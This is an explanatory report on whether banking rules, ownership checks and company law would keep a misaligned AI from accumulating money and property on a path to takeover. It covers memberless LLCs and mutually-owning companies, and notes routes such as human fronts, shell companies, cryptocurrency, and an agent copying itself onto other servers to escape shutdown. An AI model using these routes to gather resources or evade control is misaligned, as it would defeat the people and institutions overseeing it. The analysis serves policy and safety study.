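# Legal and financial barriers to AI systems accumulating money and property

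## The argument that law and banking would hold an AI back

In writing about AI risk, "takeover" means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Takeover scenarios usually involve a misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. One reason people doubt these scenarios is that they expect a misaligned AI to stay poor and therefore weak. An AI system cannot own a house or a share in a company, and no bank will knowingly open an account in its name. If it gets money by fraud, banks and police have ways to trace and freeze the money, and even successful criminals are poor next to governments.

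AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card, have made the question practical. Businesses are trying them out on paying invoices and rebalancing investment portfolios. These agents move other people's money, and the sceptic's claim is roughly that AI systems will not go on to accumulate their own.

### The premises

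Sceptics mostly offer the argument in pieces. *A Critique of AI Takeover Scenarios*, an essay on a forum where people debate such risks, complains that the plausibility of takeover has received less attention than questions such as when human-level AI will arrive. Written out in full, the argument about money goes something like this:

1. A takeover would need resources on a large scale, such as labour, machines, computing power and energy.
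2. To get resources on that scale, an actor must own them or pay for them, and so needs legal title or accounts.
3. An AI system can have neither in its own name.
4. Banks and authorities can find and freeze what an AI system obtains by deceit.
5. Whatever they miss is small beside what states and large firms command.

It would follow that a misaligned AI could not gather enough to take over.

In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI in 2023, the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued that a rogue AI with a brilliant design for a weapon would still need resources to build it. He compares the AI to Leo Szilard, the physicist who saw in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a bomb. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed, and the project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and spent billions of dollars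 over six years. President Truman, not the physicists, then decided what to do with the bombs. Lee argues that a rogue AI would also need helpers, who would have to stay loyal and keep quiet for months or years. His proposed defence is to keep humans in control of power plants, factories and drones. He does not discuss banks, so the financial part of the argument is an addition to his.

Many people on the other side accept this starting point. Holden Karnofsky thinks takeover is a serious danger, and in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* he describes a route in which AI systems with no more than human ability quickly come to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources. Lee and Karnofsky disagree about whether AI systems could get the resources, but they disagree much less about whether those resources would matter.

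The claim about ownership and payment is weaker, because a hacker can run software on a hijacked server without buying or renting it. The claim that AI systems lack title and accounts is limited to what an AI holds "in its own name", so it doesn't rule out an AI using property or accounts held in someone else's name.

### Owning, controlling and using

Ownership, control and use of a rented flat can belong to three different people. The landlord owns the flat. Her name is on the deed, she can sell it, and a court will side with her against anyone who tries to take it. She lives abroad and leaves everything to a letting agent, who controls the flat without owning any of it. He picks the tenants, collects the rent into an account he runs and decides when to call the plumber. The tenant uses the flat to sleep in and keep his furniture in, but he can't sell it or choose who moves in after him.

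The landlord's ownership usually makes very little difference to what happens in the flat. It matters when she objects to something, because she can sack the agent with legal backing. To object, she has to find out what the agent is doing and care about it.

AI systems are shut out of owning property, but nothing equivalent keeps them from controlling or using it. An AI agent that pays a company's bills has some control of the company's money, within limits the company sets, and an AI system running in a data centre uses very expensive computers. *AIs as Economic Agents*, an essay on whether AI systems should hold property, draws a similar line between an AI that owns money and one that administers it for a human owner. The essay describes the second kind as a fiduciary, meaning an agent bound to act in the owner's interest or as the owner would approve, but a misaligned AI might not act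 that way.

Companies complicate the matter further. Andres Knobel, who researches company ownership for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, points out in *Beneficial ownership definitions* that it is possible to control a company without holding any of its shares, but that most official definitions of beneficial ownership still rely on share ownership or voting rights.

### Why a company can own things and an AI system cannot

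Legal personhood is the capacity to hold legal rights and duties. *Should AIs be people too* (Brakel, 2026) lists the rights to own property, to sue and to open a bank account, and the duties to pay taxes, keep contracts and answer for negligence. Humans have this capacity because they are human, while a legal entity, such as a company or a foundation, has it because a state has decided to treat the organisation as a person separate from its members. Brakel traces the modern legal entity to 1602, when the Dutch East India Company became able to own property, make contracts and go to court as a single body.

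The law made companies legal persons for practical reasons. A company can outlive its founders, its investors can limit their losses, and anyone with a grievance can sue a single entity. Lawyers have long argued about what a company is, and Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, groups their answers into several kinds of theory. Some treat the company as shorthand for a set of agreements among people, others as a creation of the state, and others as something real in its own right. In practice, the state decides what counts as a legal person. States have granted personhood to temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the whole ecosystem of Ecuador, so being non-human does not in itself rule it out.

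Chesterman argues that most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, that none has to, and that all of them should hold off for now. His main reason is that a company consists of people, and its decisions can be traced back to them, whereas an AI system is a thing that people have made and may not understand. He objects to the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion that advanced robots might become "electronic persons" liable for the damage they do, because the manufacturer of a self-driving car could then tell a victim to claim against the car, which owns nothing. Brakel, who writes for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, adds that developers can copy an AI system thousands of times overnight, and that nobody knows whether a fine would deter an AI system.

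Brakel also distinguishes "thin" personhood, the narrow set of rights that companies have, from "thick" personhood, which includes the vote and free speech. Only the thin kind matters for the argument about money, since building up property requires being able to own, contract and sue. US law gives AI systems neither kind. The lawyer David Hoppe writes in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable* (2026) that "AI can manage assets but cannot own them."

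### Who is bound when an AI agent makes a contract

An AI agent can still make a binding contract. Chesterman cites the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states, which validates contracts made by electronic agents but does not treat the software as a person. The law attributes the agent's act to the user or principal (the person or company the agent works for), much as a slip of the pen binds the writer. If a firm's AI agent orders a thousand office chairs, the firm owes the money and owns the chairs.

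This works well while the agent does roughly what its owner had in mind, but Hoppe is concerned about cases where it does not. The doctrines that courts would use assume intent, foreseeability and clear authority, yet an agent may make a ruinous trade, or route a payment through an intermediary under sanctions, when neither its user nor its developer expected it. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), a trade-press summary of Hoppe's analysis, says the loss could fall on the user, the developer, the platform operator or some other party that the law recognises.

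This partly weakens and partly supports the sceptic's argument. Because the contracts are binding, sellers have little reason to refuse an AI agent's order, so the lack of legal personhood does not keep AI systems out of commerce. However, everything the agent buys is in the name of a person or company, which has to pay for it. If an AI system had no principal, a seller would have nobody to sue and would presumably want payment up front, which again raises the problem of bank accounts.

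### Opening an account as a person

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to establish who a customer is before serving them. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules are broader and require the bank to monitor transactions, report suspicions and keep out criminal money. In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, administers both sets of rules under the Bank Secrecy Act.

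*Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the minimum steps for identifying a customer. Before opening an account for a person, the bank must obtain a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. For Americans that is a taxpayer number, and for foreigners it can be the number of a passport or similar government document. The bank must then verify the person's identity within a reasonable time, but it can open the account first. It can check an unexpired government photo ID, compare the customer's answers with a credit agency's records, ask other banks for references, or combine these methods. The customer need not appear in person, but the bank must have procedures for customers who don't. It must also check the name against the government's lists of terrorists.

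A bank's identity checks must give it a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity. If they don't, its written procedures should set out when to refuse the account, how far the customer may use it while checks continue, when to close it and when to report the matter to the authorities. The bank keeps the identifying data for five years after the account closes.

An AI system has no date of birth, so it cannot fill in the second item on the form. It could complete the form only by using the identity of a real person, with or without their consent, or an invented identity.

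### Opening an account as a company

For a long time, a US bank could verify a company's identity just by checking papers that proved it existed, such as certified articles of incorporation or a business licence. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) described this as a weakness that let criminals and kleptocrats into the financial system anonymously. Since May 2018, banks have also had to identify the company's beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is the human being who ultimately owns or controls a company or account.

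Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, a bank must identify every individual who owns 25 per cent or more of a corporate customer, directly or through other companies. It must also identify one individual with significant responsibility for running the company, such as the chief executive, which brings the total to between one and five people.

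FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) works through an example in which Company A and Company B each own half of the customer.

| Person | Share held through Company A | Share held through Company B | Total | Beneficial owner by shareholding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan | 30% | none | 30% | Yes |
| Betty | 20% | 16⅔% | 36⅔% | Yes |
| Carl | none | 16⅔% | 16⅔% | No |
| Diane | none | 16⅔% | 16⅔% | No |

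If five people owned a fifth each, none of them would reach the threshold, and the bank would need only the name of the person in charge. That name is also all the bank needs for a non-profit corporation, whatever its structure. Stock-exchange-listed companies, regulated banks and several other kinds of institution are exempt from the test.

The bank learns who the owners are mostly from the customer. The person who opens the account certifies the owners' names to the best of their knowledge, and the bank may rely on that certification unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on it. The bank does not have to investigate the ownership structure, and it may verify the owners' identities from photocopies. A nominee is someone who serves formally as shareholder or director on another's behalf. FinCEN does not allow a nominee to be named as the owner, but it makes the company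 responsible for naming the real one.

The rules loosened somewhat in 2026. In February FinCEN let banks skip the ownership questions when an existing company customer opens another account, unless something has raised a doubt or the bank's own risk procedures call for a fresh check. On 17 November it proposed to make that permanent, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The proposal would also tighten one rule, by no longer letting owners give an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. In August, FinCEN also permanently exempted US companies from reporting their owners to its central database, and announced that it would delete what US persons had already reported. This makes the bank's own questions more important, because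 the government will not hold ownership records for most domestic companies against which to check the answers.

### Monitoring, freezing and forfeiture

Checks continue after the account is open. The bank must understand the nature and purpose of the customer relationship well enough to judge what normal activity would look like, and then monitor for transactions that do not fit. A neighbourhood bakery that starts receiving large transfers from abroad and sending them on within the hour ought to stand out. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 required financial institutions to have formal anti-money-laundering programmes. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), an April proposal to rewrite the programme rules, notes that practitioners sometimes call customer due diligence the "fifth pillar" of such a programme.

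When a customer's activity looks suspicious, the bank files a report with FinCEN, and the law forbids the bank to tell the customer about it. The report does not by itself freeze the customer's money. It goes into a database that investigators search, and they may act on it soon, much later or never.

A bank can restrict or close an account under its own terms. If the owner is on a US sanctions list, the bank must block the funds immediately, without waiting for a court order. In other cases, investigators can ask a court for a seizure warrant or a restraining order to hold the money while a case proceeds.

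Forfeiture, unlike freezing, transfers title to the state. Criminal forfeiture is part of a sentence, so it requires a defendant whom a court can convict, and an AI system cannot be one. Civil forfeiture has no such requirement, because the government brings the case against the property itself and has to show that the money is more likely than not connected to a crime. Anyone who wants the money back must file a claim under oath. An AI system has no standing to do that, and a human who did it on the system's behalf would risk prosecution for perjury. The lack of legal personhood is a real disadvantage here, because money that no person will claim in court is easy for the state to keep.

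All of this depends on someone noticing while the money is still within reach. Authorities can freeze accounts at institutions that obey the order. With cryptocurrency, the issuers of some tokens can freeze them, but nobody can freeze others. Authorities do have the power to find and freeze an AI system's takings, as the argument assumes, but it is unclear how often they would use it in time.

### Which of these rules are international

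The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, issues common recommendations that countries write into their own laws. The recommendations cover customer due diligence, suspicious-transaction reports, the freezing and confiscation of criminal property, and beneficial ownership. An AI system turned away by a bank in New York should therefore face similar rules in Frankfurt or Singapore, though practice may differ.

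Countries differ in the details. In 2022 and 2023 the Task Force strengthened its recommendations on the ownership of companies and trusts, and Open Ownership's *Leveraging information about ownership networks to improve taxation* reports that most countries now meet them by making legal entities disclose their owners to a central register. The United States has moved away from requiring this of its own companies. The certification form, the photocopies and the rule of one named person in charge are also American choices about how to carry out the general duty.

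### What the checks leave out

Bank staff establish who the customer is but seldom ask who or what makes the customer's decisions. The closest they come is asking who is in charge, and FinCEN expects the customer to name a senior official responsible for running the organisation. The rule doesn't require the bank to find out whether that official thinks about the payments or just approves whatever the software proposes.

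Knobel has examined this gap in more depth than most. His article *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering staff, starts with an artisan who sells shoes and adds layers of companies between the human and the business. In the last case, an AI agent told only to design the most appealing shoe sets up a company to test the design on buyers. Ownership checks assume that there is a human at the end of every chain of companies, but here that human asked only for a design. His earlier piece for the Tax Justice Network, *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025), considers someone who tells an AI system to make money and ends up with no share in the company it creates. He suggests counting those who benefit from a company among its beneficial owners, as Colombia does with people entitled to dividends.

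Knobel's later, blunter proposal is that every company should have at least one human who is liable for it, and that officials or licensed professionals should confirm in person that this human exists, both when the company forms and whenever it changes hands. He calls the article exploratory and the problem science fiction. The proposal would certainly make it harder to create a company with no human behind it. It would do less about a company whose liable human is real but follows an AI system's suggestions, unless the liability were heavy enough to deter such people.

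### The main replies

People who think a misaligned AI could get rich anyway have several answers, aimed at different premises:

- A human front, meaning a person who lends a name, identity or signature to someone else, knowingly or not, could hold the account while an AI system makes the decisions.
- Shell companies, which do no real business and exist to hold assets or accounts, could hide who or what is in control, especially in places whose laws keep ownership secret.
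- Company law might itself supply the missing legal person, since some scholars argue that a US limited liability company can already exist without human members.
- Cryptocurrency needs no bank, only a secret key, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) describes efforts under way to give AI agents autonomous access to it as well as to ordinary payment networks.
- An AI system could earn its money through lawful business, which would give banks and police no crime to act on.
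- Humans may hand over the resources themselves, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, argues in MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), where it expects superintelligent systems to end up running important parts of the economy and infrastructure in any case.
- A takeover might cost far less than the sceptic supposes.

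## Companies without human members under existing US law

An AI system that ran a company with no owners could rely on the company's legal personhood and would not need its own. The company could own a warehouse, sign a lease and sue a supplier, and the AI system would decide when to do these things. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that US law already allows this, more or less by accident.

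His argument is mainly about LLCs. An LLC's owners, called members, govern it through an operating agreement, a private contract they do not have to file with the state. Corporations traditionally need a board of directors and an annual shareholder meeting, but an LLC's members can arrange almost everything as they like. The stated policy of Delaware's LLC statute is to give "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract".

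### How the construction works

Bayern sets out four steps in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019):

1. A person, whom he calls the founder, files the paperwork for an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to act as a software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment the system runs on, along with any intellectual property in it.
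4. The founder withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

The software can be simple. Bayern first described the idea in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), using the example of a program that runs a network of vending machines. The program pays someone in bitcoin to install and fill a machine, checks that the person has done the work, and treats the payment as an expense like disk space. It could not handle a lawsuit, so the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

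The first step is routine, and Bayern sees little difficulty in the second and third. The dispute is about the fourth step and what happens to an LLC when its last member leaves.

### What the statutes provide

Companies lose their last member for ordinary reasons. Bayern gives the example of a family LLC whose surviving parent dies, leaving the children thirty days to decide whether to take over. The company has no members in the meantime, but dissolving it immediately would be harsh. Many LLC statutes therefore allow some time to find a new member.

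| Law | Rule for a company with no members | Bayern's reading |
|---|---|---|
| New York | It dissolves, unless a new member joins within 180 days or another period set in the operating agreement | The agreement can extend the period |
| Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act | It dissolves after "90 consecutive days during which the company has no members" | The agreement can waive the rule |
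| Minnesota | The same 90 days, counted only after a first member has joined | The rule is a default |
| Virginia | It can begin with no members | The statute sets no default time limit for replacing the last member |

The uniform act is a model text on which more than twenty states base their LLC laws, according to Bayern (2019) on the University of Oxford's law blog. It lists the rules that an operating agreement cannot change. The list includes a court's power to dissolve a company for fraud or oppression but not the 90-day rule, so Bayern infers that a founder can use the agreement to override that rule. He acknowledges that the omission may have been an oversight.

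On his reading, Virginia law suits the construction best, followed by the law of states that use the uniform act. New York law poses an extra difficulty. In a case unrelated to AI, about whether an LLC called Wythe Berry had agreed to arbitrate a dispute, the state's appeal court held that an operating agreement does not bind an LLC that has not signed it, as the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell (2025) reports. *Drawing the Line*, a note by the law firm Stradley Ronon, contrasts this with the uniform act, under which the agreement binds the company whether it signs or not. Bayern's second step needs the agreement to bind the company, so a founder in New York would presumably have to sign on the company's behalf before leaving.

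A company without members would not have to be allowed in every state. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about its internal governance. If Virginia allows such a company, a court in another state where it does business would probably accept it too.

### Scherer's objection

The lawyer Matthew Scherer answered Bayern in a series of blog posts and then in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). He reads the statutes as allowing a company to have no members only for short periods. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in his view a company stops being an LLC when the last person leaves. The statutes also put management in the hands of members or managers, which seems to presuppose that a company has at least one of them. Scherer adds that courts would reject any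 reading of the statutes that led to a result as absurd as a company belonging to a robot.

Bayern argues persuasively that the definition does not rule out companies without members. It applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and New York's statute also provides for companies that have no members for a while. The uniform act defines a member-managed company only as one that is not manager-managed, which doesn't guarantee that it has any members. He also points out that a dissolved LLC still exists while someone winds it up, which can take years, and that it can sell assets and bring lawsuits during that time.

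Bayern's answer about purpose is weaker. The grace periods are meant to give a company time to find a new member, and a grace period that never ends does not serve that purpose. Bayern says he would not defend a literal reading that led to absurd results, so the disagreement is partly about whether this result is absurd. He notes that lawyers once found it strange for a company to have a single owner. The point about winding up would also do little to help an AI system accumulate wealth, because a company that is winding up is supposed to be selling its assets and paying its debts, and the uniform act lets the last member's legal representative take charge of the process.

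### Two companies that own each other

Bayern also proposes a version that avoids most of this argument. The founder forms two LLCs with the same operating agreement, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, so the rules for LLCs without members do not apply.

Corporate law has long had a defence against circular ownership. In Delaware, for example, a subsidiary cannot vote its shares in its parent corporation, because the parent's directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. LLC statutes typically have no such rule. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Could an artificial intelligence be considered a person under the law?*, describes the paired companies for a general audience and observes that the software in charge could consist of a few "if" statements about share prices, or even decide at random.

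A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen mostly at random and paid a small sum to join. Its operating agreement requires 990 of them to agree to any change, and to be safe, the founder pays twenty of them to always vote no. Four members who like the project would work nearly as well if the agreement required all four to consent before anyone interfered with the software. Bayern thinks a single friendly member is a poor substitute, because that person could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money.

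All these versions need a person or an existing company to start them, because software with no legal standing cannot sign the papers to form the first company. Once it controls one company, it can use that company to form more. To get the first one, a misaligned AI would have to find a willing founder, trick someone into the role or use a false identity. This requirement is a much smaller obstacle than a general ban on owning property.

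### Algorithmic entities

Lynn LoPucki, then a law professor at UCLA, was alarmed by Bayern's idea and extended it in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He defined an algorithmic entity as a legal entity run by a program that makes its decisions without human participation and that no human can any longer modify. Like Scherer, he found the memberless LLC questionable, but he accepted the paired companies and thought they were probably possible in nearly every state. He then argued that partnerships and corporations could be used in much the same way.

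Bayern had ruled out corporations, reasoning that their directors must be human. But LoPucki noticed that a Delaware corporation does not need a board if its certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. To test this, he formed BA 230 Corporation, with a certificate stating that a company called BA 230 LLC would manage it instead of a board. Delaware granted the charter and accepted the corporation's annual report for 2016, which named no director. In August 2017, the state's website still listed the corporation as in good standing.

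Delaware's filing system accepted the corporation in the experiment, but a judge might rule differently. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, an article in the Northwestern University Law Review, still describes current law as requiring corporations to have human managers while letting legal entities manage other firms.

Bayern was relaxed about the consequences, because an AI system can already do most of these things with the help of one willing person. LoPucki replied that removing the person makes matters worse. Almost any human controller would stop somewhere short of utter ruthlessness, and the police can threaten that person with prison. Software is also easy to copy, and forming an LLC to go with each copy can cost as little as seventy dollars. He imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90 per cent likely to ban algorithmic entities. An entity with a copy in every one of them could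 expect one copy to survive. (If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one copy survived would be about 65 per cent.)

He expected algorithmic entities to do best in crime, but thought they would need companies to use the proceeds. Software that extorts a ransom in bitcoin can receive the money without a legal identity, but it needs one to lease an office or enforce a contract. A company provides a lawful identity, and a different human can represent it at every meeting. A false human identity would require fraud and could always be discovered.

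### The competition for charters

LoPucki did not think states would close the gap, because they make money by chartering companies. In the mid-2000s, company fees and taxes brought in more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue. Since a business can form in one state and operate in another, any state that banned algorithmic entities would lose charters to other states and achieve very little. LoPucki concluded that this competition ends with "no meaningful regulation at all".

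His main evidence was that Congress had spent nearly a decade considering bills to make companies disclose who owns them, without passing one. One forecast gave a 2016 version a 1 per cent chance of passing. He was too pessimistic, since Congress passed such a bill, the Corporate Transparency Act, in January 2021. However, the Treasury has since exempted US companies from reporting their owners, so the outcome for those companies is close to what he predicted.

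LoPucki's argument is weaker on banking, because US banks ask every company for the name of a human in charge. He answers that an algorithmic entity could hire people to open its accounts. That may well be true, but a company without human members still needs a human to deal with the bank.

In 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* brought the idea to a wider scientific audience. Law professor Daniel Gervais and John Nay, who founded the legal software company Norm Ai, published the essay in the journal *Science*. In a popular article for Technical.ly, they note that the LLC laws of several states do not require humans to oversee a company's operations, though they doubt that legislators were thinking of AI when they wrote those laws. LoPucki wanted to keep algorithms out of companies, whereas Gervais and Nay suggest teaching AI systems to obey the law. This would be valuable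 if it worked, but the takeover argument is about misaligned AI, which may not have learned to obey the law.

### What a court might do

No court is known to have ruled on a company built to Bayern's design. In Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern, Author of Autonomous Organizations* (2021), he said that such structures "already work today" but acknowledged that everything in law is open to dispute.

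*Artificially Intelligent Persons* (Banteka, 2021), the closest thing to a survey of the case law, examines the grounds on which US courts since 1809 have treated artificial entities as legal persons. Banteka finds that the courts have been inconsistent and that their decisions do not support personhood for AI. This would be a serious obstacle to asking a court to declare an AI system a person, but it is less of an obstacle to Bayern's approach, in which the legal person is the company.

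A judge who disliked the arrangement could act against it. The state can sue to dissolve a company. Courts can also disregard the legal separation between a company and its owners when the owners have abused it, which lawyers call piercing the veil. That remedy reaches the people behind a company, and here the founder may be the only person. Bayern warns that an LLC does not protect founders from liability for their own negligence, such as releasing a dangerous system. LoPucki is less confident that founders could be held criminally liable, because prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended a crime that the software chose later.

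However, somebody must first bring a case. Bayern describes a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company that owns it. They may be unhappy, but it is hard to see what legal wrong they have suffered. If a court dissolved the company, it would also have to decide whether the seller should get the house back and keep the $350,000. Bayern thinks a judge would see little point in undoing the sale.

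This argument is persuasive for a robot that pays its bills and maintains its property. It is less persuasive for a company that has cheated people, whose victims would have reason to sue, or for one that the authorities consider dangerous. The legal form would therefore protect an AI system most while it was behaving well or nobody had noticed it. Because operating agreements are private, it might go unnoticed for a long time.

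### State laws against AI personhood

Some states have passed laws to deny AI systems personhood. Idaho's 2022 law prohibits granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects or parts of the environment. North Dakota changed its general definition of a "person" in 2023 to exclude AI. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI, as well as in other things such as bodies of water and the weather. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, an article in the California Law Review, discusses the Idaho and Utah laws in connection with a view that bases personhood on human genetics.

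Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marrying, owning property, or serving as company officers, directors or managers. Legislators in other states, including Missouri and Oklahoma, have also proposed bans.

| Measure | Status | Stops an AI owning property itself? | Stops an AI running a company that humans own? |
|---|---|---|---|
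| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Yes | No |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Yes | No |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Yes | No |
| Ohio House Bill 469 | Bill, which lapses if not passed by 31 December 2026 | Yes | Only in a formal post |

The three enacted laws address the legal status of AI systems and do not regulate who or what may make a company's decisions. A bakery in Boise could let software set its prices, choose its suppliers and approve its payments without violating Idaho's ban. The laws might not stop Bayern's construction either, since the legal person there is an LLC. A Utah judge could perhaps treat it as a disguised way of recognising an AI system as a person, and the ban on recognition gives some support for that reading. Institute for Family Studies (2026), a paper against AI personhood, names the rights of business corporations as one of two existing lines of legal authority on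 which someone might base a claim for AI.

Ohio's bill comes closer to preventing software from running a company, but it also has gaps. The clause on company posts would bar an operating agreement from naming the software as manager. It is less clear that the clause would bar an agreement that named a human manager and committed the company to follow the software's decisions, and it would not stop a human director from approving whatever the software proposed. LoPucki anticipated this, and counted a company as algorithmic even if humans acted for it, as long as they followed the algorithm's instructions and could not control it. The property clause assigns whatever an AI system generates or manages to the people or organisations responsible for the system. If the responsible organisation were an LLC that the software ran, the property would go to that LLC.

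Some reformers also want humans to own companies that AI systems run. Arbel (2026) proposes such a company, called an "A-corp", partly so that the law can tie an AI system's actions to a human owner. Bills for companies run by AI have been proposed in Delaware and Argentina.

Voters seem firmly against AI personhood. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll of registered voters by Noble Predictive Insights for the Center Square, a news service. In it, 77 per cent said that people should always treat AI as a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. These answers don't show what voters would think of a company with human owners and an AI system in charge, since someone who regards AI as a tool may see no harm in an owner using it to run the business.

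## Delaware's and Argentina's bills for companies run by AI

Bayern's company relies on gaps in statutes written for people. In 2026, officials in Delaware and Argentina drafted bills that would let an AI system run a company openly, but neither has passed. Under both bills, as in Bayern's construction, the company would own the property rather than the AI system. The bills differ considerably in how many humans they would keep involved.

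### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft from 2 June, would create a regulatory sandbox, a temporary scheme in which approved firms can try something new under supervision and without some of the usual rules. It would also create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), a legal entity for use inside the sandbox.

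An AIC could own property, make contracts and be sued. Its manager must be an AI agent, which the draft defines as software that pursues predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". The draft counts the agent as a "person" for the purpose of being a manager. If the company loses its agent, the owner has thirty days to appoint another and must run the business in the meantime.

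An AIC has exactly one owner, called the member. The sandbox admits only organisations formed in Delaware, so a person who wanted an AIC would have to own it through another company. The member can read every record the AIC keeps, take out profits and dissolve the AIC at will. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so if someone cheated the company or took its money, the AI agent would need the member's help to get anything back through the courts.

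The draft blocks both of Bayern's main designs, at least for AICs. An AIC with no member dissolves, and the operating agreement cannot change this, so a founder cannot set one up and then withdraw. One AIC also cannot be the member of another, so two of them cannot own each other. But the member can be an ordinary Delaware LLC, and the draft does not require that LLC to have human members. If Bayern is right about ordinary LLCs, an LLC that no human owns could own an AIC. It would still need a human point of contact and would have to disclose its key personnel's criminal convictions to the committee that decides whom to admit.

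### The capital requirement

An AIC has to be "adequately capitalized", which means that it passes five tests:

- It can continue as a going concern.
- It has enough capital for the businesses it is in.
- It can pay its debts as they fall due.
- Its assets exceed its liabilities plus a minimum capital amount.
- It holds at least that minimum in cash or in safe short-term securities.

Delaware's Secretary of State would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. If it were $100,000, an AIC that owed $400,000 would need more than $500,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash. It could not pay out profits if doing so would take it below the minimum.

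In return, the member gets limited liability. If the AIC was adequately capitalised when it caused harm, the member is not liable for that harm merely because it owns the company. The member loses this protection if it used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or if it let the AIC do business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose.

One clause makes an AIC's debts its own, but another requires the member to keep adding money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and the AIC's creditors can enforce that duty. If an AIC lost a $5 million lawsuit that left its liabilities greater than its assets, the member would apparently have to put in more money, which is not very different from paying the judgment. A court would have to reconcile the two clauses. The conflict may just be a drafting error, since the scheme is meant to attract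 companies by offering a liability shield.

### Admission, records and shutdown

A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. Delaware's Secretary of State would chair it, and the Attorney General, the Chief Justice of the state's Supreme Court and the chair of the state's AI Commission would also have seats. The governor would appoint two Delaware lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary of State would choose the other two members. The committee would have thirty days to decide, with some extensions allowed, and nobody could appeal its decision to a court.

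The committee can exempt applicants from state rules and licences they ask to avoid. It cannot waive criminal or consumer protection law, and a state agency can block the waiver of any rule it enforces.

Before an AIC deals with anyone, it must disclose who its member is, that the company is a temporary test with a liability shield, when the test should end, that Delaware does not endorse it, and where to complain. The draft defines the other party to a deal as an organisation and explicitly excludes individuals. Read literally, this would let an AIC sell flour to a bakery but not a loaf of bread to an individual.

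The AI agent must document everything it does in a signed record. The member must keep these records, along with the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after leaving the sandbox, and officials can inspect them. The records would be very helpful for working out how an honest agent made a mistake. They are weaker protection against a misaligned AI because the agent writes them itself, so the member would also need an independent record of what the agent did.

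The draft addresses Hoppe's worry about intent by presuming that the agent knows anything it can derive from its training and intends any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. Someone suing an AIC would therefore not have to prove what was going on inside a neural network.

Each applicant must also swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" its AI agent, and must describe what it would do in an emergency. The Secretary of State can suspend an AIC immediately and order its dissolution if there are reasonable grounds to believe that it has broken the law, acted outside its approved purpose or harmed the state's interests. Creditors, the Secretary of State and the Attorney General can also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC.

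These powers would work well against an agent that runs where its owner thinks it runs, but they would not stop a copy that the agent had started on someone else's servers. The draft also relies on the applicant's oath and written plan, and does not itself require anyone to demonstrate that the shutdown works.

An AIC could go into any lawful business except banking, if the committee approved. The local news site Spotlight Delaware asked the principal drafter whether that might include a small nuclear power plant. He said "fair enough" and added that he did not believe a company would actually do it.

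Each test must end within 24 months, and the sandbox closes 30 months after it starts. The Act expires 36 months after it becomes law, which leaves up to six months to set up the sandbox.

### Who wrote the Delaware draft

John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger, wrote the draft, which came out of a state committee that had studied the subject for a year. The committee's chair, Patrick Callahan, argues that AI agents are already trading and that nobody is clearly accountable when they go wrong. As an example, he said the investment bank Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock-trading platforms.

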